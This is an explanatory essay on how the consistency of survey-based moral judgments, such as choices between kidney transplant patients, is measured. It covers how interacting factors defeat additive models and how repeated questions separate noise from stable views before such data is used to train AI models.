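# How moral judgments become inconsistent as scenarios add interacting factors, and how they can be corrected before models are trained on them

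## What is an inconsistent moral judgment, and how is it measured?

A moral judgment is a verdict about what someone ought to do, or about which of several people has the better claim to something. Researchers collect these verdicts in surveys, and some now train AI models on the answers, hoping that a system that helps allocate scarce medical resources, for example, will follow the values of the people it affects. They usually use pairwise comparisons, questions that describe two options or two people and ask which should be chosen. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers in an online study which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

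| Factor | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work possible afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Each row is a factor, a feature of the scenario that may affect the verdict. The dependent and the longer wait favour A. The extra ten years of life and the greater capacity for work favour B, and weight could favour either. A conflict like this within a single comparison is called a trade-off.

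The answers split almost evenly, with 52.9% for A and 47.1% for B. An even split can arise in different ways, some of which involve no inconsistency.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

An even split between A and B can occur when every participant is perfectly consistent, with half always choosing A and half always choosing B, or when every participant chooses at random each time. To tell these cases apart, Boerstler and colleagues showed the comparison to each person up to 20 times over two weeks. On average, participants gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time, so most of the split was disagreement between people. A very uneven split is evidence of consistency by itself, because if 99% of all answers name the same patient, very few people can have been wavering.

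A person's moral judgments can be inconsistent when they answer an identical question differently at different times. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) points out that people object when someone calls an act wrong one day and acceptable the next, with no new facts and no reason for the change. People don't object in the same way when a diner orders different dishes on different days. The two moral verdicts cannot both be correct, and there is usually no reason to think the person was a more competent judge on one day than on the other. The objection no longer applies if the person has a reason for the change, such as a good argument they heard in between. Noise is the variation in a person's answers that does not reflect any change in the facts or in their considered view.

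People who label data already distinguish between stability, which is an annotator's agreement with themselves, and reproducibility, which is agreement among annotators. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes this distinction from the methodologist Krippendorff. Low stability lowers reproducibility, since people who cannot repeat their own answers will struggle to match anyone else's. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also measures the two separately. Its annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, even though different annotators' ratings of meaning correlated at just 0.445.

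Judgments can also be inconsistent when no question is repeated. If a third patient, C, is added, someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A has given three answers that no single ranking of the patients could produce. Checking for this kind of inconsistency saves the time and money needed to ask questions again.

The weights a person gives to the factors can also shift over time. Suppose a participant cares mostly about dependents in the first week and mostly about years of life in the second. If one patient in the repeated question is ahead on both, the answer will stay the same even though the person's way of deciding has changed. An answer may also flip back and forth while the weights stay the same, if the person's weighted considerations for the two patients are almost equal.

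### Counting changed answers

The kidney studies measure changes of answer with response stability, the share of repeated showings of one scenario on which a person gives their own more frequent answer. Someone who sees a comparison ten times and picks A on eight of them scores 80%. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study from an overlapping team, write it as:

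response stability = (showings on which the person chose their dominant answer) ÷ (all showings)

The dominant answer is the patient whom the person chose at least half the time. One of the two patients must account for at least half the choices, so response stability cannot fall below 50%. A score of 75% is therefore only halfway between the lowest possible score and perfect consistency.

Stability scores are inflated when each question is repeated only a few times. A person who sees a question once automatically scores 100%. A person who answers by coin toss on two showings will score 100% half the time and 50% otherwise, for an average of 75%. With more showings this average falls slowly, to 69% with four, 66% with six, 62% with ten and 59% with twenty. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated scenario twice per session and analysed people who had completed three to five sessions, so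 a participant who answered entirely at random would have scored 62–66% on average.

This inflation is much smaller for consistent people. Someone with an 86% chance of picking the same patient each time will score 88% on average over two showings and barely more than 86% over six. Using only a few repeats therefore mainly inflates the scores of the least consistent people, who are presumably the ones a researcher most wants to find.

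Political scientists use a related measure called intra-respondent reliability, the proportion of respondents who give the same answer when asked an identical question twice. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) measure it in surveys where respondents choose between two profiles, such as election candidates or housing developments, whose attributes the researchers set at random. They repeat the first question at the end of the survey. Guessing would give a reliability of 50%. When they re-ran eight published studies, reliability ranged from 73.0% to 80.7%, with an average of 77%. These were political and policy choices, so the figures apply to verdicts about patients only by analogy.

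The two measures run on different scales. Take a person who picks A with probability 0.86 on every showing, independently of what they picked before. They agree with themselves across two showings if they pick A both times or B both times:

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

A response stability of 86% and an intra-respondent reliability of 76% can thus describe the same behaviour. Conversely, the 77% average reliability from the political surveys corresponds to someone who picks their favoured profile about 87% of the time, very close to the 86.4% stability for the two kidney patients above. The gap between 86.4% and 77% therefore doesn't show that people are more consistent about kidney patients than about politics, because the two figures are different measures.

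The conversion is only approximate for a real group, because it assumes everyone is equally steady. If half the group never wavers and the other half pick their favoured patient 72% of the time, the average is still 86%, but average agreement across two showings rises from 76% to 80%. Real groups are at least this mixed. On the hard comparisons in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. The conversion also assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second, which fails if people remember what they said.

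The time between the two showings also matters. In one survey about housing developments, Clayton and colleagues found that 88% of repeated answers matched within a session and 79% matched across sessions. In a second housing survey, with respondents from a different pool, the figures were 61% and 55%. A repeat after a few minutes mainly reveals slips and guesses. A repeat after several days can also reveal a different mood or a change of mind, so reliability figures taken over different intervals do not measure quite the same thing.

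When a moral survey asks for ratings instead of choices, the analyst has to decide what counts as a change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, and asked them again about a week later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or back. A pairwise comparison records only the crossings, so it misses changes in how strongly a person feels but also ignores much harmless variation.

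### Inferring weights from answers

Nobody can observe the weights a person gives to dependents or years of life. Researchers have to infer them from many answers at once, and the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each patient a score. The log-odds of choosing A over B, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, then equals the difference between their scores. In the kidney studies the score is a weighted sum of the patient's factors, so that:

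ln [P(choose A) ÷ P(choose B)] = sum over factors of weight × (A's value − B's value)

As an invented example, suppose a person gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 1.4 to each dependent, and ignores everything else. Patient A, with 10 years to gain and one dependent, scores 1.0 + 1.4 = 2.4. Patient B, with 20 years to gain and no dependents, scores 2.0. The gap is 0.4, so the odds of choosing A are e^0.4, or about 1.49 to 1, which gives a probability of 60%. If A had a second dependent, A's score would rise to 3.8, the gap to 1.8 and the probability to 86%.

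The model therefore includes wavering. When the gap is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either patient, and as the gap widens, their choice becomes more consistent.

This version is also additive, so each factor adds a fixed amount to the case for a patient, whatever the other factors are. A second dependent adds 1.4 whether the patient stands to gain five years or twenty-five. Many people may not think that way, and the model will treat some of their deliberate answers as errors. It also cannot represent a settled preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, because three scores can always be put in order. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave its effect on their results for later work.

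With a model for each session, a researcher can ask whether the person is still deciding in the same way. Keswani and colleagues fit one model to a participant's 60 answers from one session and another to the 60 answers from a later session. They generate 10,000 random comparisons, have both models predict a choice for each, and count how often the predictions match. Some matches will be luck. Two unrelated models that each pick the left-hand patient half the time will match on half the comparisons. Model stability is the agreement between models fitted to different sessions, corrected for this:

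model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A value of 1 means identical predictions, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If the invented person's weight on a dependent falls from 1.4 to 0.8 in a later session, the predicted choice flips to B in the comparison where A has one dependent, because A now scores 1.8 against B's 2.0. Where A has two dependents, A scores 2.6 and is still the predicted choice. Researchers who repeated only the two-dependent version might see a few more changed answers and attribute them to carelessness. Because weights can change without reversing a prediction, Keswani and colleagues also track the weights more directly. They use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs,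 to estimate how much each factor contributes to a session's model. They then square the change in each factor's contribution from one session to the next and add up the squares.

Sixty answers are not many for working out how a person decides, which limits what agreement between models can show. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with an artificial respondent that always follows the same rule. It gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer, breaks ties by number of dependents, then by years of life gained, and so on. They applied the rule to the scenarios that real participants had seen and fitted a model to each session. The models agreed with each other only about 88% of the time, before any correction for chance. For real participants the figure was about 80%, so the shortfall to explain is closer to 8 percentage points than 20.

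They read that shortfall as evidence that people change their decision process from session to session. This may be right, but the shortfall alone doesn't show it, because the artificial respondent made no random errors and never changed its rule. A real person with fixed weights who occasionally picked the "wrong" patient would give each session's model slightly different data, and that alone would lower agreement below 88%. A fairer baseline would give the artificial respondent a realistic rate of random error.

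In the same study, models of different people agreed about 73–75% of the time, compared with 80% for models of one person across sessions. People probably resemble themselves more than these figures suggest, because the researchers fitted the within-person models to single sessions and the between-person models to all of each participant's sessions. Limited data therefore lowered the within-person figure more.

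### Why questions need repeating, and why designers shuffle them

Most surveys that collect moral preferences for AI systems ask each question once, so they cannot distinguish a person who would choose A every time from one who would choose it 55% of the time. Recruiting more people gives a more precise estimate of how answers split, but it does not show whether the split comes from disagreement between people or inconsistency within them. Fitting a model to each person's answers does not fully resolve this. If an additive model fails to predict a tenth of someone's choices, those choices might be slips, or they might follow a rule that the model cannot express.

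The same difficulty affects experiments on framing, which test whether the wording of a case changes people's verdicts. Suppose 50% of one group approves of an act under one wording, and 40% of another group approves under a second wording. This could happen if 10% of people would change their verdict, or if 30% would switch from approval to disapproval and 20% would switch the other way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing different people cannot by itself give an accurate estimate of the extent of these effects, and they instead test the same people under both wordings.

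If a survey contains no repeated questions, researchers can still estimate its average reliability. Clayton and colleagues take pairs of questions that differ in, for example, seven attributes, then six, then five, measure how often a respondent's choices agree at each step, and extrapolate to zero differences. In all eight of their political surveys, the estimate came close to the reliability they measured directly. However, this method cannot identify which respondents or answers are unreliable. Boerstler and colleagues accept that one session may be enough where the better claim is obvious, or where the application needs only 80–90% stability.

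Repeating a question shows how much a person's answers vary, but usually not why. Clayton and colleagues list several mechanisms that would produce imperfect reliability. A respondent may have a firm preference but make mistakes. The researchers interpret their own data this way when they estimate a swapping error, the probability that a recorded choice is the opposite of the underlying preference. Or a respondent may feel 60% inclined towards one option and choose it 60% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. Some people may randomise on purpose. Somebody who thinks two patients have equal claims can name a different one each week without changing their view.

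Designers can at least stop the layout of the question from distorting the measurement. Boerstler and colleagues randomly swapped the patients between left and right and reordered the list of factors, so that participants would be less likely to recognise a repeated comparison and more likely to think it through afresh. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept their dilemmas in the same order but changed the characters' names. Participants who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to look consistent. They may also habitually favour one side of the screen. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand patient will look perfectly consistent if the layout never changes, but will contradict themselves every time the patients swap sides between two showings.

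In practice, neither problem seems to be large, at least in political surveys. Clayton and colleagues randomly assigned respondents in three surveys to a swapped or an unswapped repeat, and the measured reliability differed only slightly. None of the 9,472 respondents across their surveys reported noticing a repeated question, though most had no particular prompt to mention it. More telling evidence comes from a smaller survey, in which the researchers asked 134 people to explain their final choice and say whether anything had given them second thoughts. Many described their reasoning with some care, and none indicated that they had seen the pair before.

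## When does a changed verdict reflect interacting factors and not inconsistency?

Suppose a survey respondent gives a kidney to a patient because she has a dependent, and a few questions later passes over another patient who also has one. The two scenarios probably differ in other ways. Perhaps the second patient would gain only a year from the transplant, and the respondent thinks a dependent matters only if the patient will live long enough to look after them. In an interaction like this, the effect of one factor on the verdict depends on the value of another. Someone who follows such a rule can seem to change their mind about dependents repeatedly without contradicting themselves.

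### A consistent judge who looks erratic

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown attaches some illustrative numbers to it:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the top row and subtracts 2 in the bottom row. The size of the interaction is the difference between those two effects, 2 − (−2) = 4. If there were no interaction, happiness would have the same effect in both rows and the difference would be 0.

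Suppose a judge uses this table to decide who should receive a benefit that would make them happy. The judge says yes to every virtuous applicant and no to every vicious one. An analyst who doesn't suspect the rule fits an additive model, in which happiness has one fixed value. The closest additive table has 5 in both virtuous cells and 1 in both vicious cells. Happiness gets a value of zero because its good and bad effects cancel out. Every entry is wrong by 1, and a fifth of the variation in the judge's numbers is left over as apparent error. The model is even worse at predicting the awards. Since it gives happiness no value, it predicts a 50% chance of a yes for every applicant, even though the judge is certain about each one.

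An interaction can make an additive model inaccurate even without reversing a factor's effect. If a respondent gives weight to dependents only when the patient stands to gain at least ten years, an additive model will fit one intermediate weight, which is too low for those patients and too high for the others.

### Kagan's objection to adding up factors

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they test whether a factor matters by describing two cases that differ only in that factor and asking whether one is morally worse. The best-known example comes from James Rachels, who asked whether killing is worse than letting someone die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes in planning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Most people think Jones is as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is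 in itself no worse than letting die.

Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to generalizing from this pair of cases to all others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* quotes the assumption he identified, that if a factor matters at all, then any two cases that differ only in that factor must differ morally. He claimed that this relies on what he called the Additive Assumption, that the status of an act is the sum of the separate positive and negative effects of its factors. On that assumption, killing contributes the same amount in every case, so if it contributes nothing in the bathroom cases, it contributes nothing anywhere.

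One of Kagan's objections is that this method contradicts itself, because other pairs of cases give the opposite result. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* (Woollard, 2012) gives an example in which a mountain rescue worker is driving two injured people to hospital. In one version, the driver passes a man whom a rolling boulder is about to crush, because stopping to save him would cost the two passengers their lives. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road, and the driver clears the way by pushing it onto the man. One person dies and two live either way, but driving on seems permissible and pushing the boulder does not. Rachels's reasoning would therefore imply that killing is both worse and no worse than letting die.

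Kagan also asked why factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some other way. Addition may be right, but it needs an argument. If factors multiply, one that matters a great deal in most cases can make no difference in a case where another factor is zero. Woollard reports that Kagan also worried that the method relies on people to detect any moral difference just by consulting their reactions. She quotes a comparison from Richard Trammell: if you mix two wines with green persimmon juice and can't taste the difference, that doesn't mean the wines are the same. Jones's willingness to let a child die for money could easily hide a moral difference in the same way.

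People who accept that factors interact can explain this by denying either that factors combine by addition or that each factor has a fixed weight, two ideas that Kagan distinguished. Suppose a judge scores each patient by multiplying the years that patient would gain by the number of people who would benefit, counting the patient and any dependents.

| | No dependents | One dependent |
|---|---|---|
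| 10 years gained | 10 | 20 |
| 20 years gained | 20 | 40 |

On one account, years and people each make a fixed contribution, and the judge multiplies them. On the other, the judge adds, but a dependent is worth 10 points when the patient gains 10 years and 20 points when the patient gains 20. Both accounts produce the same four numbers, so a survey of verdicts couldn't distinguish them. The choice matters more to philosophers. Anyone who says a dependent's contribution is fixed has to explain what a "contribution" is, if not the amount the dependent adds to the total. Frances Kamm has defended a principle closer to the second account, that a property can behave differently in one context than in another.

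### Can additivity be rescued?

Some critics of Rachels think the bath cases mislead for reasons unrelated to addition. Warren Quinn argued that killing is harder to justify than letting die, but that an unjustified killing isn't necessarily worse than an unjustified letting die. His analogy was that the police can justify entering your home more easily than other people can, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than an ordinary one. If Quinn is right, killing could carry the same extra weight in every question about what is permissible, and the bath cases would miss it because they are about how badly two villains behaved. Researchers may likewise find different interactions when they ask survey participants "how wrong was this?" than when they ask "may she do this?"

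In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Scott Hill attributes conflicting verdicts about killing and letting die to faulty intuitions. In one of Hill's pairs of cases, Jones is about to gas his cousin, a child, when he sees that an unrelated leak will kill the child anyway, and he does nothing. In the other version, he insists on repairing the leak so that he can release his own gas. Hill finds this at least slightly worse. In cases from a rival philosopher, Kopeikin, only a coin toss settles whether someone kills or lets die, and the two acts seem morally equal. Hill says at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken, and he thinks the coin toss distorts the second. He argues that focusing on luck makes different acts seem the same, as when two equally drunk drivers mount a kerb and only one hits a family.

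On Kagan's view, killing could matter in one pair and not in the other, so Hill's "must" assumes much of what Kagan denies. But the luck explanation might still be right, and that would be a problem for surveys. A respondent who is distracted by the coin toss today will probably be distracted by it next week too. Their answers could therefore be stable but mistaken, and repeating the question would not reveal the mistake.

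Defenders of additivity have a more direct reply, which is to change the list of factors. Brown attributes this move to Graham Oddie. In the example about happiness, we can replace "is the person happy?" with "does the person get what they deserve?", where virtuous people deserve to be happy and vicious people deserve to be unhappy. The four cases keep their values, but they now fit an additive rule exactly, with 4 points for virtue and 2 for getting one's deserts:

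| | Gets what they deserve | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 2 | 0 |

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also explains the example in terms of desert, and he recommends this approach generally. He sees additivity as a constraint on how we should organise our thinking about value. If the values on our first list of what we ultimately value don't combine additively, he thinks we should revise the list.

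This is good advice for survey designers. If respondents care whether a patient will live to raise a child, it may be better to describe that directly than to rely on a model to infer it from years and dependents. But Brown reports Oddie's proof that the remedy fails when one of the four cases is better than the other three, which are equally good. The interaction then remains however we re-sort the four cases into two new yes-or-no factors. A judge who gives extra priority only to patients with both a dependent and many years to gain follows a rule of this kind.

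Brown's own defence of additivity is more general. The simplest statement of additivity is that the value of X and Y together equals the value of X plus the value of Y. This can't be right, because "X and X" is just X, which would make the value of X equal to twice itself and therefore zero. The mistake is to count the overlap between X and Y twice. Brown's corrected version is:

value of (X and Y) = value of X + value of (not-X or Y)

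where the last term covers only what Y adds to X. With this definition, any set of verdicts on complete cases is additive. To get the numbers for the happiness example, assign −2 to "not both virtuous and happy", 0 to "not both virtuous and unhappy", 2 to "not both vicious and unhappy", and 4 to "not both vicious and happy". The last three are true of a virtuous, happy person, and 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The other three cases come out right too.

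The arithmetic works, but it doesn't help predict verdicts, because it takes four separate numbers to describe four cases. A model with that much freedom can fit any set of verdicts, so it can't predict the verdict in a new case. Brown accepts that additivity in this sense rules nothing out, and regards that as the point. Kagan attacked the stronger idea that each factor contributes the same amount in every case. Brown's proof does nothing to restore that idea, which is built into the additive models that researchers fit to moral surveys.

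### What an additive model cannot represent

*A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling, 2023) shows more exactly where such models fail. In Keeling's version, each factor has the value 1 if present and −1 if absent. The model multiplies each value by the factor's weight, adds the results, and recommends the act if the total is high enough.

One of Keeling's examples involves a bomb with two switches, both currently up, that explodes only if the switches are in different positions. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one. We should panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards, but not if both do or neither does. The total has to be negative in the two cases in which we shouldn't panic, but it is w₁ + w₂ if both get through and −w₁ − w₂ if neither does, and these can't both be negative. Adding a constant would not help, because the two cases in which we shouldn't panic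 would require it to be negative and the two in which we should would require it to be zero or positive.

Additivists can answer that the example lists the wrong reasons, because the villains' progress matters only insofar as it affects whether the bomb will go off. Keeling accepts this as a reasonable reply, and it is much the same as Oddie's argument about desert.

Keeling's main argument uses more ordinary rules. Sometimes we should act only if two considerations are both present, as when a witness should affirm a statement only if doing so would be both honest and just. Sometimes either is enough, as when you should go into a shop if it sells either of the last two things on your list, baked beans or a purple scarf. In both examples the considerations have equal weight, so the total is exactly 0 when only one is present, and the model needs a rule for ties. If ties count as "yes", it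 can't represent the witness's rule, and if they count as "no", it can't represent the shopper's.

The proof is sound for the model as Keeling defines it, but a statistician would probably find it less troubling, because adding a constant of −1 to the total gives the "both" rule and adding +1 gives the "either" rule. Keeling considers such a constant and argues that it fails as an account of how reasons work, but that need not worry someone who only wants to predict verdicts. Adding a constant does not fix the models used in the kidney studies, however. They predict a choice from the difference between two patients' scores, so a constant added to both scores cancels out. Suppose a judge gives priority only to patients who have both a dependent and many years to gain, and otherwise has no preference. An additive model that gives each factor some weight will wrongly predict that the judge prefers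 a patient with one of these features to a patient with neither.

### Evidence that moral factors interact

In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) tested whether factors interact in ordinary people's verdicts, as part of their work on the agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model. According to this model, people intuitively evaluate the character of the person who acts, the act itself and its results, and combine the three into a moral judgment.

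In the first experiment, 525 people recruited online read about a man whose doctor suspects that he has syphilis. The man has been either faithful or unfaithful to his wife, and he either tells her what the doctor said or lies about it. Two weeks later, he learns either that it was a false alarm or that he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms. Everyone read all eight versions in random order and rated how morally acceptable the man's conduct was, from 1 to 10.

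Averaged over the other factors, telling the truth raised ratings by 4.44 points, loyalty by 1.86 and the good outcome by 0.55. But loyalty did not have the same effect everywhere. The researchers' estimates imply these ratings for the versions in which the couple fall ill:

| | He lies | He tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| He has been unfaithful | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| He has been loyal | 3.1 | 8.3 |

The husband's loyalty adds 1.1 points if he lies and 2.3 if he tells the truth. The interaction is 1.2 points, about two thirds the size of loyalty's average effect and far too large to be due to chance. Remarks from the pretest suggest why it occurs. Several people said that a loyal husband who lies may have been loyal only because he never had the chance to cheat. For them, the lie changed what his loyalty showed about him, so they had a reason to give his loyalty less weight and were not just being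 inattentive.

The rating scale may also have contributed. Someone who gives the unfaithful liar a 1 can't go any lower, so the scale compresses differences among the worst cases. That could make loyalty seem to matter less in those cases even if people's underlying views were additive.

The other interactions are weaker. Loyalty and a good outcome reinforced each other by 0.36 points, while truthfulness and a good outcome weakened each other by 0.34. Both results are statistically significant, but they came from an exploratory analysis. Dubljević and colleagues describe the first as occurring only when the man lies and the second only when he has been loyal. If those patterns were real, the three factors should have shown a three-way interaction, but the test for one was not significant (−0.18, p = 0.55). It is safer to conclude that each interaction exists on average than that it depends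 on the third factor.

Seeing all eight versions may have encouraged people to compare them, so each of the 786 participants in a second experiment read only one version of a situation. The experiment also included a higher-stakes story, in which a martial arts instructor confronts an armed hijacker on a small plane. He wants either to protect the passengers or to keep some stolen jewels, he either calms the hijacker or cripples him, and everyone else on board either lives or dies. The three factors varied in strength in this story. The effects of character and consequences also depended partly on the moral principles a participant endorsed, so the weight of a factor can vary with the person judging as well as with the scenario.

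### Too many interactions for one person's answers

The ADC experiments used three factors. Surveys meant to train an AI model may use more, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly as factors are added. Eight factors that can each take two values produce 2⁸ = 256 scenarios. An additive model needs 8 main effects, one for each factor. Allowing each pair of factors to interact adds (8 × 7) ÷ 2 = 28 terms, for a total of 36, not counting interactions among three or more factors. Participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues answered 60 questions per session, which would give fewer than two answers per term.

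Sixty answers are too few to detect all but very large interactions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each question asks for a yes or no on a single scenario, the design is perfectly balanced, and the answers split about evenly. To estimate a main effect, the analyst compares 30 answers with the other 30, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±25 percentage points. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so the analyst must compare four groups of 15, and the margin doubles to about ±51 points. Suppose having a dependent raised a patient's chance of a "yes" by 40 points when the patient had many years to gain and by 20 points otherwise. With 60 answers, the analyst would very likely miss this 20-point interaction, and it would take about 400 to reduce the margin to ±20 points. Testing all 28 pairs of factors wouldn't solve the problem, because at the usual 5% threshold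 one or two would look significant by chance.

Pooling respondents solves part of this problem. Dubljević and colleagues had 4,200 ratings, plenty to estimate average interactions. But those averages may not describe any particular person. If half the respondents care more about loyalty when the man tells the truth and half care more when he lies, the average interaction could be zero even though nobody's judgments are additive.

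Their data can't show whether an individual's changed verdicts reflect interacting factors or inconsistency. Each participant gave eight ratings, and a model with every possible interaction among three factors has exactly eight terms: a baseline, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. This model would fit any participant's ratings perfectly, even random ones, so an analyst using it would mistake noise for interactions. An additive model would avoid that error, but the analyst would then mistake any real interactions for noise.

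### How repeated scenarios separate interaction from noise

An additive model can make interactions between factors look like inconsistency. In the pooled results of Dubljević and colleagues, such a model left a variance of 5.87 unexplained within respondents. Adding the pairwise interactions reduced this to 5.72, so about 2.6% of what had looked like noise was a shared pattern that the additive model couldn't represent. The remaining 5.72 shouldn't all be treated as inconsistency either, because the model gave every respondent the same weights. Someone who consistently cares more than most about honesty also adds to the unexplained variance.

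Showing people the same version twice would separate noise from stable judgments that the model failed to capture. The facts don't change between showings, so no interaction can explain a change in the rating. If ratings vary independently around a stable personal view, the noise variance is half the average squared difference between a person's two ratings. If those ratings had always differed by 2 points, the noise variance would be 2² ÷ 2 = 2, and the other 3.72 would reflect the stable judgments that the model missed.

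The same reasoning works for choices. Suppose an additive model mispredicts 22% of a person's answers to new questions, and the person contradicts themselves on 18% of repeated ones. If the person's swapping error is e on every question, two showings will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 18% gives e = 10%. Now let m be the share of scenarios on which the model gets the underlying preference wrong. The model mispredicts an answer either when it is wrong about the preference and the person answers accurately, or when it is right and the person slips:

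0.22 = m × 0.90 + (1 − m) × 0.10

This gives m = 15%. The person's slips alone would have caused a misprediction rate of 10%, and the rest comes from the model. The calculation is approximate because people probably slip more often on close calls than on easy ones.

When a person repeatedly gives an answer that an additive model gets wrong, an interaction is only one possible explanation. The person may instead care a lot about the first five years of extra life and very little about the next five, which a model with a fixed weight per year will also miss. To test for a particular interaction, researchers can vary only the two factors they suspect, hold everything else constant, and show each of the four combinations several times. This takes far fewer questions than testing all 28 pairs, but they have to choose the pair in advance. When a survey has many respondents and few repeats, researchers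 can also use scientific regret minimization to look for patterns that a simple model misses. This method has been applied to Moral Machine data on driverless-car dilemmas.

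## Do people contradict themselves more often when a scenario holds more trade-offs?

In repeated choices between two kidney patients, people change their answers more often when the factors are evenly split than when nearly all favour one patient. It is much less clear that people also change their answers more often when factors are added but the split stays even. Scenarios with only one trade-off provide a baseline for judging the kidney results.

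### A single trade-off, judged three times

In the study described in the first section, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Each dilemma is a choice between one life and five. In the footbridge case, for example, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man into its path. The researchers matched the dilemmas closely in length and structure. The midpoint of the rating scale meant "neither". Of the 288 people in the main analysis, 241 also gave usable answers in a third session after another week.

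The share of people whose rating crossed the midpoint varied a lot between dilemmas:

| Dilemma | First to second session | Second to third session |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 20% | 16% |
| Shark | 16% | 17% |
| Expedition | 16% | 15% |
| Baby | 12% | 10% |
| Footbridge | 10% | 7% |
| Transplant | 8% | 6% |
| Average | 14% | 12% |

People were about two and a half times as likely to reverse themselves on Gas as on Transplant, and ranking the dilemmas by how often people reversed themselves gave nearly the same order in both intervals. The number of trade-offs can't explain this, because it never changed. In the usual version of Transplant, a surgeon kills a healthy person to use their organs, and most people firmly reject that. Reversals on Transplant were rare but large, averaging 4.6 points on the seven-point scale in the first interval. Some of these people may have misread the scale, since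 someone who moves that far probably wasn't wavering near the midpoint.

These rates are not directly comparable with response stability in the kidney studies, because participants could answer "neither". About 14% of ratings reversed outright, and another 11% moved on to or off the midpoint. If the people who gave those midpoint ratings had tossed a coin instead, about half of the 11% would also have reversed, so 14% + 5.5% = 19.5% of verdicts would have differed between the first two sessions. By the formula in the previous section, 2e(1 − e) = 19.5% gives e = 11%, or a response stability of about 89% if everyone is equally steady. Counting only the outright reversals gives 92%. A single trade-off is therefore enough to cause a fair amount of inconsistency.

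The reversals were spread across many participants rather than coming mostly from a few erratic people. If everyone had had the same 14% chance of reversing on each of the six dilemmas, 40% of participants would have reversed on none, 40% on one and 16% on two. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and 16%. Among ratings that changed but stayed on the same side of the midpoint, close to half (45%) became more extreme, so people were not simply becoming more confident and moving towards the ends of the scale.

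Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used the third session to test whether people had changed their ratings for a reason. Changes made for a reason should mostly last, but people who had changed a rating between the first and second sessions were more likely to change again, with odds about three times as high as for other people. For reversals, where a rating crosses the midpoint, the odds were nearly five times as high, and a second reversal returns a person to the side where they started. Participants' own reports also gave little support to the idea that they had changed their ratings for a reason. About 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one, but they accounted for about 17% of the changed ratings, which means they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else.

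Dilemmas are written to set moral concerns against each other, which might make people's ratings of them unusually unstable. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their results with earlier studies of other moral questionnaires, some of which ask people whether they agree with general statements. The correlation between first and second ratings of the dilemmas averaged 0.66, which was typical of those studies. This is some evidence that conflict within a scenario is not the main source of inconsistency. But the comparison is loose, because many of the questionnaires add up several answers, which averages out noise and raises the correlation. A correlation also depends on how much people differ from one another, so people may change their answers much more often on one set of questions than on another with the same correlation.

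### Easy and hard kidney comparisons

Boerstler and colleagues, whose patients A and B appeared in the first section, asked people to return for up to ten sessions. They analysed 19 participants in Study One, which used simpler comparisons, and 52 in Study Two, which used more complicated ones. In Study Two, response stability was close to 99% for uncontroversial comparisons and about 86–88% for controversial ones.

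Part of this gap is arithmetic. If 99% of all answers name the same patient, average response stability must be at least 99%, whereas a 53–47 split guarantees only 53%. Comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees will therefore look stable whatever trade-offs they contain, so the result for controversial comparisons is more informative. In those comparisons, people contradicted themselves on roughly one showing in eight.

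The two studies do not show that people answer simpler comparisons more consistently. Across both, participants changed their answers to controversial comparisons about 10–18% of the time on average. In Study Two, the averages were about 12–14%, so both ends of that range seem to come from the simpler comparisons in Study One. The samples are too small to conclude much from this. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% margin of error would be about ±7 points for an average over 19 people and ±4 for an average over 52.

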